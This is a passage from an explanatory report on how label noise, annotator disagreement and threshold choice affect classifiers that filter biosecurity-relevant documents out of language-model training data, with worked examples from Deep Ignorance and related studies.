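Research on offensive or unsafe conversation has far more data, though it depends less on technical knowledge. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models judge responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the responses. Earlier research had found that people disagree more than models on such tasks, so Oesterling and colleagues think the rate for human annotators would probably be higher.

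They also studied 350 DICES conversations, each rated by 123 people. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters had judged the whole conversation, although the instructions asked only about the model's reply. Others understood the task but considered it unsafe for a model to change the subject when a user said something harmful, a case the instructions did not cover. A majority vote would have overruled both groups without showing that the first needed clearer instructions and the second had found a gap in the policy.

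### Language models as annotators

A language model does not get tired and can apply a long definition to every page, so it should reduce careless errors. It did so for the expert classifying laboratory tests, although that expert also rejected the models' consensus in at least one case.

A model that labels consistently is not necessarily accurate. In *Science or advocacy?*, a study of policy claims in health research, a model classified 200 abstracts three times, with kappas of 0.90 to 0.98 between runs. Its kappas with individual human reviewers were lower, at 0.77 to 0.88, even though the reviewers could have looked at its answers. The model interpreted the instructions consistently, but slightly differently from the reviewers.

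Different models may score the same documents differently. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, GPT-4.1 gave the preprints an average score of 1.16 out of 5, while gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. A developer who removed everything above a fixed score would end up with a very different corpus depending on which model did the scoring. The prompt also affects the labels. O'Brien and colleagues told their model to give borderline pages the proxy label, so pages that might have divided human reviewers all received the same label, and the finished seed set does not show which pages these were.

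A single model therefore mostly applies one reading of the prompt. This is useful because the developer can inspect the wording, change it and label everything again. But if the reading is wrong, it produces systematic label errors, which are worse for a classifier than scattered disagreement. Using several models brings some of the disagreement back. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, a human reviewer agreed with two models on 134 of 137 records where the models agreed with each other, so agreement between models may be a fair sign of an easy case. But models trained on much of the same text are likely to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

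### What WMDP and the published filters report

Li and colleagues had at least two experts from different organisations check every question in WMDP, but they do not report how often the experts agreed. Their rule for sensitive questions amounted to removing any that either reviewer flagged, but they do not say how many of the 122 rejected biology questions were flagged by only one. That number would have been a rare direct measure of how well specialists agree about which knowledge is hazardous.

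O'Brien and colleagues also give no agreement figure in their main description of the filter. Agreement statistics need at least two independent judgements of the same document, and none of the filtering projects describes people making such judgements. Any precision and recall figures these projects report compare a classifier with labels that, as far as the published accounts show, no second person has checked.

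## What a classifier learns from wrong labels

Label noise is the difference between the labels in a seed set and the labels that the intended definition would give. A classifier learns from wrong labels in the same way as from right ones. The damage depends on how many documents are mislabelled and which ones they are.

### Random, class-dependent and document-dependent noise

Frénay and Verleysen's survey *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (2014) classifies label noise by what affects the chance of an error. With random noise, every document has the same chance of getting a wrong label, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button once in fifty documents. With class-dependent noise, the chance depends on the document's true category. Annotators without a scientific background might miss one hazardous document in five but wrongly flag only one harmless document in fifty.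 With document-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the content. An annotator might judge papers on bacteria well but flag anything that mentions influenza.

The survey gives a medical example of class-dependent noise. Doctors may confirm an illness with a biopsy but use a weaker test on the healthy comparison group, because a biopsy would be too invasive. The healthy group then contains more of the errors. A seed set has the same weakness if its developer checks the hazardous examples more carefully than the harmless ones.

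Document-dependent noise probably best describes the wrong labels in most seed sets. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls it the more realistic setting because people are more likely to mislabel ambiguous items than easy ones. Frénay and Verleysen add that experts may be less reliable on unusual items because they have seen few similar cases. However, Frénay and Kabán wrote in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (2014) that it was not yet clear which type of noise was the most realistic.

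### Why more data overcomes random noise

Suppose a classifier is wrong about a share e of documents, and random noise has reversed a share r of the labels. The classifier disagrees with a label either when the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or when the classifier is right and the label is wrong:

disagreement = e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × r = r + (1 − 2r) × e

If a random 20 percent of the labels are wrong, a classifier with a true error rate of 5 percent disagrees with 23 percent of the labels, and one with a true error rate of 10 percent disagrees with 26 percent. Both rates overstate the true error, but the more accurate classifier still has the lower one. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random noise preserves the expected ordering of classifiers, so a developer can still choose the one that fits the noisy labels best.

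The noise makes the choice harder because it narrows the gap between the two classifiers from five percentage points to three. The number of labelled documents needed to detect a gap is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many. The gap shrinks to zero as r approaches 50 percent, and at 50 percent no number of documents is enough.

### How class-dependent noise moves the threshold

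Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out what happens when the two error rates differ. Let a be the share of harmless documents that annotators label hazardous, and b the share of hazardous documents that they label harmless. Now take a group of documents that look alike to the classifier, and let the true probability be the share of them that are hazardous. Some get a "hazardous" label because they are hazardous and the annotators noticed, and others because they are harmless and the annotators made a mistake. Adding the two gives:

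noisy probability = (1 − a − b) × true probability + a

The formula requires a and b to add up to less than 1. Otherwise the labels carry no information or point the wrong way.

With a at 2 percent and b at 20 percent, the noisy probability is 0.78 times the true probability, plus 0.02.

| True probability that a document is hazardous | Probability learned from the noisy labels |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.02 |
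| 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

A developer who removes everything that scores above 0.5 therefore removes only documents with a true probability above about 0.62. The filter has become more lenient because the annotators missed some hazardous documents, not because anyone chose to relax it. If the classifier learned these noisy probabilities exactly, no document could score above 0.80, and a developer who borrowed the threshold of 0.939 from Chen and colleagues would remove nothing.

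The order of the documents does not change, because a higher true probability always gives a higher noisy one. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), an astronomy study, points out that a classifier can learn the best possible scores directly from labels with this kind of noise, and that the only difficulty is finding the threshold. A developer who knew a and b could adjust the threshold to account for the noise. In this example, a threshold of 0.41 on the noisy scores would remove documents with a true probability above 0.5.

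Natarajan and colleagues also showed how to make the correction during training. With these error rates, the developer would weight mistakes on documents labelled hazardous by 0.59 and mistakes on documents labelled harmless by 0.41. Natarajan and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough classifier, corrections for this noise can bring the error rate close to the best that correct labels would allow. On one synthetic dataset, their methods were more than 88 percent accurate with 40 percent of the labels corrupted.

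These corrections require the error rates, or at least a weight that works. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this as a bottleneck in practice, because most methods need either the rates or a way to estimate them, using clean labels or several labels per item. An outsider cannot estimate a and b for the published seed sets without independent labels for the same documents.

### Why rare categories suffer most

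Suppose the same annotators label 10,000 documents, of which 1 percent are hazardous.

| | Labelled hazardous | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Almost 98 percent of the labels are right, but 198 of the 278 "hazardous" labels, or about 71 percent, are wrong. Harmless documents far outnumber hazardous ones, so even a small error rate on the harmless documents produces more "hazardous" labels than the annotators correctly give to hazardous documents. If half the documents were hazardous, annotators with the same error rates would produce 4,000 correct "hazardous" labels and only 100 wrong ones.

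Adding hazardous documents to a seed set makes its "hazardous" labels more reliable. If annotators instead labelled a random sample from a corpus in which 0.2 percent of documents are hazardous, about 93 percent of their "hazardous" labels would be wrong.

Label noise also distorts estimates of how common the rare category is. In the table, hazardous documents make up 1 percent of the total but appear to make up 2.8 percent. Frénay and Verleysen give a similar medical example, in which a condition affects 10 percent of patients but appears to affect 14 percent because 5 percent of the test results are wrong.

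A classifier could still learn something useful from the labels in the table. Annotators gave the "hazardous" label to 80 percent of the hazardous documents and only 2 percent of the harmless ones, so with enough examples the difference would be clear. But there are only 100 hazardous documents to learn from, and a flexible classifier might memorise the 198 wrong labels as well. Frénay and Verleysen describe an experiment on sorting text by topic in which reversing 5 percent of the labels badly harmed the performance of three standard methods, reportedly because some topics had only a few examples.

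Testing a classifier against noisy labels is also misleading. A perfect filter would remove exactly the 100 hazardous documents in the table. Measured against the annotators' labels, its precision would be 80 percent. Its recall would be only 29 percent, because it would keep the 198 harmless documents that the annotators wrongly flagged. The survey gives the milder case of a spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5 percent. If 6 percent of the test labels are wrong, its measured error rate could be from 5.5 to 6.5 percent.

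Overall accuracy is also of little help here. If 1 percent of documents are hazardous, a filter that kept every document would be 99 percent accurate. In filtering for weapons knowledge, one kind of mistake matters more than another. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) notes that research on label noise has largely aimed at overall accuracy and has neglected such cases.

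### A seed set that labels all virology hazardous

Suppose a developer finds hazardous examples by searching for virus names, and so labels every virology paper in the seed set "hazardous". Most of these papers are about vaccines, plant diseases or the spread of colds, and are harmless under the developer's definition. This is a systematic label error because the same kind of document is repeatedly mislabelled.

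Within virology, a is now 100 percent and b is zero. The formula multiplies the true probability by zero and adds 1, so the noisy probability is 1 for every virology paper. A paper on the common cold gets the same score as one on making a pathogen more dangerous.

Adding more labels of the same kind would make this worse. A classifier trained on 50 virology papers might link words about viruses to hazard only weakly, but one trained on 50,000 would link them strongly. A larger sample brings the classifier's output closer to the average label for each kind of document. That helps when errors are random and most labels are right, but here the average label for a harmless virology paper is wrong.

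*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states that when noise depends on the document, the two error rates must add up to less than 1 for every document. It is not enough for the labels to be informative on average. The virology seed set might easily pass a test of average accuracy. If harmless virology papers made up 1 percent of it and were all mislabelled, but every other label were right, 99 percent of its labels would be correct. Frénay and Verleysen warn that the overall error rate can be almost zero even when errors are concentrated in particular areas.

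Real seed sets are unlikely to be wrong about an entire field, but smaller concentrations of errors can also do harm. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found that, with two categories, the ideal classifier tolerates uniform random noise until half the labels are wrong. When the errors fell near the boundary between categories, even a little noise could lower performance. Disputed documents such as the vaccine article are likely to be near such a boundary. Methods for reducing the effects of label noise also lost accuracy when the noise depended on the items' features.

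Document-dependent noise is not always so harmful. The survey describes an older study of a simple linear classifier in which every item too far from the typical example of its category was mislabelled. The true error rate hardly changed, apparently because the wrong labels reduced the influence of outliers. But the measured error rate was badly distorted and could make the classifier look better than it was.

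Labels written by language models also seem to contain systematic errors. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, used Llama 3 70B to label a dataset of semantic relationships, and about half of its labels were wrong. Its mistakes were spread unevenly, depending on how the categories were related, and three language models made similar mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues used a closely related model to label their web pages, but their task had only two categories, so the same error rate probably does not apply to their labels.

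### Seed sets with unchecked harmless examples

Often nobody has checked the harmless examples in a seed set, even though someone chose the hazardous ones. The retain set for WMDP, for instance, may include hazardous papers that keyword filtering missed.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied this problem using a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. A biologist could name proteins that belonged in the database but, if asked for some that did not, could only answer "all other proteins". Some of those did belong but were missing from the database. Elkan and Noto therefore treated all the other proteins as unlabelled instead of negative, an approach called positive-unlabelled learning.

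The method assumes that every labelled example really is positive, and that the labelled examples are a random selection of all the positive ones. Let c be the share of positive examples that have a label. A classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled examples then learns:

probability of having a label = c × probability of being positive

This is the class-dependent formula with a = 0 and b = 1 − c. If c is 0.4, even an obviously positive example scores only 0.4, but dividing every score by 0.4 gives the right probability. To estimate c, Elkan and Noto averaged the classifier's scores on labelled examples held out of training. These are all positive, so their scores should average about c if the categories do not overlap much.

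The test used 2,453 known members of the database and 4,906 records drawn at random from a general protein database. An earlier manual search had found that 348 of the random records belonged with the known members. A classifier trained with all the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.947. When the labels for the random records were withheld, dividing the scores by c gave 0.931, and a variant that counted each unlabelled record as partly positive and partly negative gave 0.942. The missing labels therefore lowered F1 by at most 0.016.

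Hazardous documents are unlikely to meet the method's assumptions so well. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that most data of this kind is biased, for example because the labelled positives were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. A hazardous paper on a well-known pathogen was probably much more likely to enter WMDP's forget set than one on an obscure technique.

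The share c then varies from one kind of document to another, which can put the scores in the wrong order. Suppose a page about a famous pathogen has a 30 percent chance of being hazardous, and 80 percent of the hazardous pages like it have labels, so it scores 0.24. A page about an obscure technique has a 90 percent chance of being hazardous, but only 10 percent of the hazardous pages like it have labels, so it scores 0.09. Dividing both scores by the same number doesn't change their order, and any threshold low enough to remove the second page would also remove the first.

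The keywords used to build the retain set may have made this bias stronger. Any hazardous papers that remained would tend to use unfamiliar words, and the classifier would learn to treat those words as signs of harmless text. The other assumption is also doubtful, because some papers in the forget set may be harmless.

### Confident learning

Developers can also look for wrong labels directly. Confident learning is a method for finding documents whose labels conflict with a classifier's predictions. The process has three steps:

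1. The developer trains a classifier on part of the labelled data and scores the rest, then repeats this with different parts until every document has a score from a classifier that did not train on it.
2. By comparing the scores with the labels, the method estimates how often documents in each true category received each label, and therefore how many labels are wrong.
3. For each document, it subtracts the probability of the most likely other label from the probability of the label the document has. It then flags the documents with the lowest results, up to the estimated number of errors.

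Suppose an annotator labelled a document harmless, but the classifier assigns it a probability of 0.05 of being harmless and 0.95 of being hazardous. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives −0.90, so the document would be near the top of the list for review.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They then showed flagged items to five paid workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51 percent of the flagged errors. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong across the ten datasets, and about 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The true figures may be higher, because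 nobody reviewed the items the method did not flag.

Some of these errors were disagreements. In a set of IMDB film reviews labelled as positive or negative, the workers rejected 725 labels. A majority chose the opposite label for only 173 of these, and the workers reached no majority on the other 552. People will probably find it even harder to agree on whether a virology paper is hazardous than on whether a reviewer liked a film.

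Confident learning is good at finding isolated mistakes, such as a cake recipe labelled "hazardous". It helps less when annotators disagree about a whole group of documents. If half of them labelled articles on vaccine production hazardous and half labelled them harmless, the classifier would give all these articles middling scores. The method might flag a few, which could alert the developer to an unclear definition, but the developer could not tell from the flags which half of the annotators was right.

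Confident learning would make things worse with the virology seed set. The classifier would agree with the wrong labels, so the method would not flag them. If one careful annotator had labelled a few harmless virology papers correctly, the classifier would disagree with those labels, and the method would flag them as errors.

Northcutt and colleagues state that the method assumes class-dependent noise, which they consider reasonable because people are more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player. Frénay and Kabán cite researchers who say that label noise is impossible to detect without some such assumption. The virology labels show why, because they fit a definition under which all virology is hazardous just as well as they fit a narrower definition that the annotators applied badly.

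Human review can settle a disagreement between a label and the classifier only if the reviewers apply the intended definition independently. Northcutt and colleagues guided their reviewers with examples of each category that the classifier was confident about. This is sensible for photographs of animals, but with the virology seed set, the texts that the classifier confidently marked as hazardous would include harmless papers, and reviewers might learn to make the same mistake as the classifier.

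A larger classifier may not help. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. They describe this as reproducing systematic errors to a greater degree. They studied only images, but a larger text classifier could plausibly learn its annotators' habits more closely too.

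### Can a classifier improve on its teacher?

Rathi and Radford tested whether a stronger classifier could learn from a weaker one without copying all its mistakes. They trained small "teacher" classifiers, each using a language model with 13 million parameters, on up to half of their labelled medical data. The teachers then labelled the other half, and Rathi and Radford used those labels to train "student" classifiers, which used a language model with 224 million parameters. They did this once with classifiers that labelled individual tokens and once with classifiers that labelled whole documents.

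The students that labelled tokens did better than their teachers on the test set, while those that labelled documents did consistently worse than theirs. This is discouraging for filters that remove whole documents, like those of O'Brien and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues.

The difference may be partly due to the number of examples. The full training data had 8.2 million labelled tokens but only 128,000 documents, so the teacher's mistakes could average out over far more examples when the student labelled tokens. However, neighbouring tokens are not independent examples, and the experiment does not separate this explanation from others.

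In a related test, Rathi and Radford gave every token the label that Claude Sonnet 4 had assigned to the whole sentence or document containing it. Many of these labels were wrong for individual tokens, but classifiers trained on them were only slightly worse than those trained on the more precise token labels. This fits the theory, because the ordinary words in a medical article also appear in many non-medical documents, where they have the right label.

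The researchers scored the student token classifiers against labels from their feature-based method, which also produced the teachers' training labels. A higher score therefore shows only that a student agreed more closely with that method's labels, including any systematic errors in them. For example, a student that exactly reproduced the study's odd definition of "medical" would get a perfect score.

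The teachers were also weak because they were small and had limited training data. An expert who understands the science but applies too broad a definition makes different mistakes, which a larger student would have no obvious reason to correct. Labels for hazardous knowledge probably contain more errors of that kind.

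## From a score threshold to millions of removed documents

A small change in a trained classifier's threshold can remove millions more documents. The filter from *Deep Ignorance* is the easiest to follow because *Deep Ignorance* reports the thresholds and, for most versions of the filter, the share of documents removed.

### The blocklist and the classifier

The filter ran on two corpora. The first, used in the main phase of training, contained 409,935,485 English-language web documents. The second contained 89,061,637 documents for a shorter final phase, in which developers train a model on higher-quality, more specialised text. About 35 percent of these came from a collection of academic papers.

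Every document first went through the blocklist, which has 6,178 terms. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B extract candidate terms from WMDP's forget papers. They kept only terms that the model confirmed were relevant to biological risk on their own and that were not too common in general biology. A term could stay if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in the forget papers, so some terms may appear more often in general biology than in those papers. The 100 terms they published as a sample include virus names, routine laboratory supplies and whole fields of research.

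The filter keeps any document with fewer than two blocklist terms without further checks. (One sentence in the paper sets the cut-off at "more than two" terms, but the rest of the paper and a blog post by O'Brien and colleagues set it at two or more.) The single-stage version removes every document with two or more terms. The two-stage version sends those documents to the classifier, a fine-tuned copy of the small language model ModernBERT-Large, and removes the ones that score above the threshold.

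| Corpus | Filter | Share removed | Documents removed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Main phase | Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 34.5 million |
| Main phase | Both stages, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 3.9 million |
| Final phase | Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 8.3 million |
| Final phase | Both stages, threshold 0.0105 | 4.96% | 4.4 million |
| Final phase | Both stages, threshold 0.5 | 2.02% | 1.8 million |

In the main-phase corpus, adding the classifier at a threshold of 0.5 kept about 30.7 million documents that the blocklist alone would have removed. In the final-phase corpus, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0105 removed another 2.6 million documents, with the same definition, labels and classifier. A threshold of 0.5 removed more than twice as large a share of the final-phase corpus as of the main-phase corpus, probably because the final-phase corpus had more scientific papers. A developer who reuses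 a threshold on another corpus can therefore expect it to flag a different share of documents.

Both filters in the paper's main results used only the blocklist on the main-phase corpus. They differed only in the final phase, where the "strong" filter again used the blocklist alone and the "weak" filter used both stages with a threshold of 0.0105. The classifier and the labelling behind it therefore had no effect on which 34.5 million documents the filters removed from the main-phase corpus. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model filtered with both stages throughout, at a threshold of 0.5. Its filter removed about 5.7 million documents in total, compared with 42.9 million for the strong filter.

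### Why 44 percent precision does not carry over to the corpus

The conference version of the paper repeats the blocklist's precision of 44 percent and recall of 98 percent. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as the reason the filter removed more than 8 percent of the training data. But they come from a test set that is very different from the training corpus. In the test set, 10,809 of 30,330 documents, or 36 percent, had the proxy label. The published figures imply that the blocklist flagged about 80 percent of the test documents, but it flagged only 8.42 percent of the main-phase corpus.

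The precision on the corpus follows from three quantities. In a corpus of N documents, the number of hazardous documents that the filter removes is recall × prevalence × N. The total number it removes is flag rate × N. Dividing the first by the second gives:

precision = recall × prevalence ÷ flag rate

The researchers counted the removed documents, so the flag rate is known to be 8.42 percent. With that flag rate and a recall of 98 percent, precision would be 44 percent only if the prevalence were 0.44 × 8.42 ÷ 0.98, or about 3.8 percent, which would be about 15.5 million hazardous documents in the main-phase corpus. The next table compares this prevalence with two lower values.

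| Assumed prevalence | Hazardous documents | Precision of the blocklist | Harmless documents it removes | Highest possible recall with both stages at 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.8% | 15.5 million | 44% | 19.3 million | 25% |
| 1% | 4.1 million | 12% | 30.5 million | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.4 million | 1% | 34.1 million | 98% |

The last column follows from the flag rate of the two-stage filter. The filter removes 0.94 percent of the corpus, so the hazardous documents it catches can make up at most 0.94 percent of the corpus. If the blocklist's precision on the corpus was 44 percent, the two-stage filter at a threshold of 0.5 missed at least three-quarters of the hazardous documents. If prevalence was only 0.1 percent, the same filter could have caught almost all of them, but about nine out of ten of the documents it removed would have been harmless.

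The table assumes that the blocklist's recall was also 98 percent on the corpus. If recall was lower, precision was lower too. Even with perfect recall, precision cannot exceed prevalence divided by the flag rate. For the blocklist, that limit is about 12 percent when prevalence is 1 percent.

Nobody knows the true prevalence of proxy knowledge in the real corpora. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' accuracy on them, because labelling enough documents would have been very difficult. In their seed set, Llama 3.3 70B gave the proxy label to 8,538 of 74,865 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, or 11.4 percent. If these pages were typical of the flagged documents, the blocklist's precision on the corpus was about 11 percent, and the proxy knowledge it caught made up about 0.96 percent of the corpus.

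This estimate is very close to the 0.94 percent that the two-stage filter removed at a threshold of 0.5. The match is only weak confirmation, because the classifier had learned partly from Llama's labels. The estimate is probably too high under a narrower definition, since it counts borderline pages as proxy knowledge. Knowledge that would directly help an attacker is presumably much rarer.

The same web pages lowered measured precision from 58 percent on WMDP documents alone to 44 percent. The test set contained 6,637 web pages that Llama had judged harmless. They were included because the blocklist had flagged them, so every one counted as a false positive. The 44 percent therefore partly depends on how many of these pages the researchers chose to include.

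### Long documents

Many documents are too long for ModernBERT, which can read 8,192 tokens at a time. The filter splits them into chunks, scores each chunk, and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless chunks, a harmless document of one chunk has a 1 percent chance of removal. A harmless document of 20 chunks stays only if the classifier passes all 20. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so the document has about an 18 percent chance of removal.

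Errors within a document are probably not independent. A classifier that wrongly flags one chapter of a virology textbook may well flag the next one too. The errors would then fall on fewer documents, so the average risk for a 20-chunk document would be below 18 percent, but the risk for that textbook would be far higher. If each chunk fills the model's window, 20 chunks come to about 160,000 tokens, the length of a substantial book. Most web pages are much shorter, so the added risk from having many chunks matters mainly for books, theses and long reports.

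The blocklist is also more likely to flag long documents, because it counts terms without adjusting for length. Suppose blocklist terms appear at random in harmless medical writing, on average once every 10,000 words. A 1,000-word article would then have about a 0.5 percent chance of containing two or more, and a 20,000-word book would have about a 59 percent chance.

Chen and colleagues tried a different kind of term matching, scoring each document by the density of hazardous names in it. Density makes long and short documents comparable, but a 300-page report with two dangerous pages could score too low to be removed. Removing a document because of a single chunk catches those two pages but also discards the other 298. Rathi and Radford built a token-level filter meant to avoid that loss.

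### Documents that the classifier never reads

In the two-stage filter, the classifier scores only the documents that the blocklist has flagged, and it can only return some of them to the corpus. The other 91.58 percent, about 375 million documents in the main-phase corpus, never reach the classifier, so even a threshold of zero would not remove any of them. The filter's recall is the blocklist's recall multiplied by the classifier's recall on the flagged documents. If the blocklist catches 98 percent of hazardous documents and the classifier flags 90 percent of those, the filter catches about 88 percent.

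The 98 percent figure is weak evidence of the blocklist's recall on web pages. The test set's hazardous documents were WMDP papers, rewrites of those papers, and 1,027 web pages. The blocklist had already flagged all the web pages, so it could not miss any of them. The rewrites are only a slightly better check, because the researchers told the model to keep all technical terminology in at least one of the formats. A forum answer that explained a dangerous procedure in everyday words, with fewer than two blocklist terms, could not have entered the test set or the classifier's training data as a web page. If 1 percent of the main-phase corpus is hazardous, each percentage point of recall that the blocklist loses leaves about 41,000 more hazardous documents in the training data.

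The blocklist is meant to save computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running the classifier on the flagged documents in the main-phase corpus used about 0.2 percent as much computation as training the model. Running it on every document would have raised this to about 2.6 percent, assuming that the documents the blocklist passed were as long on average as the ones it flagged. That is a modest amount for an experiment of this size, though a larger classifier would need more.

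### How researchers have chosen thresholds

O'Brien and colleagues "settled on" a threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5 percent of the final-phase corpus. They limited tuning to avoid overfitting (adjusting the filter too closely to the particular data they had). They say they preferred to remove too much rather than miss proxy documents. This preference explains why the threshold is low, but not why they chose 5 percent rather than 2 or 10.

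Chen and colleagues trained a model at each of several thresholds. This method shows how a threshold affects the finished model, as far as the test questions can measure it, but it takes a lot of computing. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, and every additional threshold would have needed another run.

Rathi and Radford mostly used the threshold with the highest F1 score on held-out web documents, which they considered the fairest balance between precision and recall. This is reasonable for comparing filtering methods, but it is a drawback in a deployed filter that F1 does not reflect how harmful each kind of error is. In other experiments, they instead set the share of tokens to remove, from 3 to 50 percent. Over that range, they found that removing more text could compensate for a poor classifier if the model was large enough,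 but also did more damage to other abilities.

A team can also set a standard before looking at the results. *What Should We Remove?* (October 2026) did this for a related problem, removing test questions from training data, and required a precision of at least 90 percent. The best precision at any threshold tried for similarity of meaning was about 21 percent, so the researchers selected none. At one of the lower thresholds, a review confirmed that 52 of 59 sampled removals were mistakes, though the researchers warn that this is not an estimate for the whole dataset. A stricter threshold didn't always reduce mistakes. The share of mistaken removals in the sample rose from 20 percent at a threshold of 0.95 to 25 percent at 0.98.

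A developer who decides to remove 5 percent of a corpus can always find a threshold that does so, even with a poor classifier. Starting with a required precision instead may show that the classifier is not good enough to use.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

The usual theoretical answer is to choose the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general formula. Let p be the probability that a document is hazardous. If correct decisions cost nothing, removing the document has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Keeping it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a false negative. Removal is at least as good as keeping when the first quantity is no larger than the second, which happens when:

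p ≥ cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If keeping a hazardous document is 99 times as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold is 0.01, so the developer should remove any document with more than a 1% chance of being hazardous, even if it is almost certainly harmless. Elkan compares this to a bank sensibly refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

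The formula can also be used to calculate how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify a given threshold. A threshold of 0.0105 would be right if a false negative were about 94 times as bad as a false positive. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 would be right if a false positive were about 15 times as bad as a false negative. But neither team set its threshold by comparing the harm of the two errors, and the scores came from different classifiers, so the two numbers are not on the same scale. They therefore don't show that Anthropic's researchers cared more about losing chemistry lessons than about weapons.

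The formula also requires p to be a real probability. The online guide *Cost-Sensitive Learning* warns that many models rank items correctly but give uncalibrated scores, so the share of positives among items scored at 0.1 may not be 10 percent. O'Brien and colleagues do not mention checking calibration in their description of how they trained their classifier.

Scores from a seed set are also likely to be off because the share of hazardous documents in the seed set differs from the share in the corpus. About 34 percent of the documents in the seed set had the proxy label, compared with perhaps 11.4 percent of the documents that the classifier received from the corpus. Elkan's correction for this difference uses odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p). It multiplies a document's odds by the odds of a hazardous document in the new collection and divides by the odds in the old one. Here the multiplier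 is (0.114 ÷ 0.886) ÷ (0.341 ÷ 0.659), or about 0.25. A score of 0.5, or even odds, becomes odds of about one to four, a probability of about 20 percent.

The correction assumes that the hazardous documents in the corpus resemble the hazardous ones in the seed set, and likewise for the harmless ones. This is doubtful, because about 90 percent of the proxy examples in the seed set were scientific papers or rewrites of them. The calculation is still a useful warning against reading a score of 0.5 as "more likely than not".

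A developer who is unsure how much of the corpus is hazardous is therefore also unsure where to set the threshold for an uncorrected score. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that prevalence and the severity of each kind of error affect the best classifier only through a single ratio, in which they are multiplied together. Two developers could agree on how bad each error is and still want different filters, because one believes 1 percent of the corpus is hazardous and the other believes 0.1 percent is.

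A more basic difficulty is that the two costs can vary from case to case. Elkan notes that a bank's loss on a fraudulent payment, for example, depends on the size of the payment. Similarly, missing a detailed laboratory protocol is worse than missing a news story about one. The costs also depend on what else is in the corpus. If fifty pages explain the same fact, removing one of them has little effect, whether the fact is dangerous or harmless. The formula treats each document separately, so it is better for exposing a developer's assumptions than for calculating an exact threshold.

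### Who should choose

An engineer can report how many documents each threshold removes and what kinds they are, but someone must also decide how many harmless documents are worth losing to remove one more hazardous one. Biosecurity specialists are better placed to judge what an attacker might gain from a missed document, and working biologists and doctors to judge what they would lose from a model that knows less about their field. It would be sensible for the company to ask both groups and have a named person take responsibility for the result. The experts would not agree on a number, since the experienced reviewers in Greene and colleagues' study could not agree on how much research was of concern, but consulting them would at least reveal the disagreement before training began.

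The main argument for a low threshold is that a biological attack could be catastrophic, while the loss of a harmless page is trivial. O'Brien and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. Their blocklist removed nearly a tenth of the documents, most of them probably harmless, with little effect on most general benchmarks. They concluded that removing too little is a more common concern than removing too much. But they also warn that such large removals may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect. The harm would fall mostly on one area of science, so an average over general subjects would measure it poorly.

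The strength of the argument depends on how much difference one more hazardous document makes. If a capable model could learn something dangerous from a handful of pages, a limit of 94 harmless documents removed for each additional hazardous one might be far too low. If the filter also missed hundreds of other documents with the same information, removing one more isn't worth losing 94 harmless ones. The right limit is probably different for a rare technical detail than for a well-known fact about influenza, but a single threshold treats both the same way.

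Shilov and colleagues sort documents into three groups instead of two, with the third for documents about which the classifier is uncertain. They train the model on these normally, but confine what it learns from the clearly hazardous documents to a set of parameters that they later switch off. This reduces the effect of uncertain scores, but developers still have to choose two thresholds to separate the groups. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training a model against the unwanted knowledge, and notes that the best documents for each purpose may differ. The researchers did not test how sensitive their method was to classifier errors, so it is not yet clear how carefully a developer would need to choose the documents for either purpose.

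## What audits find in the removed and the retained text

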